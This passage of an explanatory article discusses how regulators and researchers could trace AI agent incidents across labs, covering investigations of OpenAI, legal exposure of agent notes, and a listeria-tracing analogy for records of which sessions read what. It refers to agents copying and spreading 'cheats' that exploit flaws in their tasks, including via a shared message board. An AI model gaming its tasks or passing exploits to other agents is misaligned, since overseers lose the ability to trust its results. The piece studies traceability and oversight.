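American authorities have relied on their general powers instead. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Bot Mutiny reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It also reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

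### What openness costs a lab

Wijk and colleagues could trace the July message board only because OpenAI chose to give them access. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis and could redact non-public information from their report. They write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend entirely on the company's goodwill for access, so they have to weigh how closely they can scrutinise the company without losing that access.

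A lab that discloses more can also look more dangerous. If lab A reports nine in ten of its incidents and lab C reports one in ten, A will appear nine times as likely to be the source even if their models behave identically. The Commission's scientific advisers raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the wiki incident until Reuters had reported it, although the Commission says it received an incident report from the company at some point.

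The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But that doesn't protect the records behind the report. Steptoe, a US law firm, says that opponents in a lawsuit can demand the notes that agents write, and may use them as evidence of what a company knew or intended. The transcripts that would let investigators trace a behaviour could therefore also be the most damaging in court. They can also mislead a court when an agent misunderstands events. PHASEONE10841, for example, was wrong about why other agents had joined its board.

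US aviation law offers a partial solution. It keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages suits, but allows courts to use the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI incidents would let investigators say which model probably started a behaviour without deciding who pays damages.

Liability rules also affect record-keeping. If only originators had to pay, lab B would want logs showing that its model had copied the cheat, and lab A would be better off without any. If every lab that couldn't account for its sessions owed a default share of the damages, both would have a reason to keep records, since those records could reduce what they owed. One manufacturer got out of Sindell's lawsuit because it had a record of when it began making DES.

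### What food tracing can teach

Food safety authorities can trace an infection through several companies without waiting for an invitation from any of them. When a patient in the US has a serious infection such as listeriosis, a public laboratory sequences the bacteria's genome and adds it to PulseNet, a network the CDC launched in 1996. Other agencies sequence bacteria from food and factories. If samples from different patients match closely, investigators ask those patients what they ate, then follow purchase and delivery records back to a common supplier.

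In late 2014, this system linked 35 listeriosis cases in 12 states. Of the 31 patients whose food histories investigators obtained, 28 had eaten packaged caramel apples, which came from several brands. The companies that recalled their caramel apples had all bought fruit from one Californian supplier, Bidart Bros., and bacteria in samples from its packing plant matched those from patients. Later experiments suggested that the makers had unknowingly helped the bacteria multiply. Pushing a stick into the apple forces juice under the caramel, where listeria grows quickly.

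The supplier is like lab A, and the caramel apple makers are like lab B. None of the makers could have found the common source from its own records, because each knew only its own suppliers and customers. A similar system for AI would need equivalents of several kinds of record.

| Food tracing | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Genome of the bacteria | A standard description of the behaviour, with a sample of the code or text |
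| Code on each delivery | A label on each shared file or message, naming the session and model version that wrote it |
| What each patient ate | A log of what each session read before it showed the behaviour |
| Supplier records | The model's parent, its teachers and the sources of its training data |
| Number of people who ate the food | Number of sessions launched, and how many of them were exposed |
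| Stored samples | Saved weights and contexts that investigators can rerun |

Each lab could keep its transcripts private and send short records to a public body, which would ask for more when two records matched. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. That would make independent checks easier, but it could expose private data and working attacks.

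The first row of the table is the hardest to fill because an agent can copy the idea of a cheat and write entirely new code, whereas a bacterium's genome changes slowly. The public body could classify cheats by the flaw they exploit, much as security researchers give each software vulnerability a number. But this would put copies and independent inventions in the same category, so investigators would still need the reading logs to tell them apart.

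Unlike a collection of bacterial genomes, a shared collection of cheats could itself become a reservoir from which the cheats spread, if agents could read it or developers trained models on it. The public body would have to keep it off the open web and out of training data.

Current European rules would supply some of these records. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. But this duty applies only to model providers, and in the invented case neither lab can see what the other's sessions did. The log that connects the two labs' sessions belongs to the server company, which has no duty under Article 55 to keep it.
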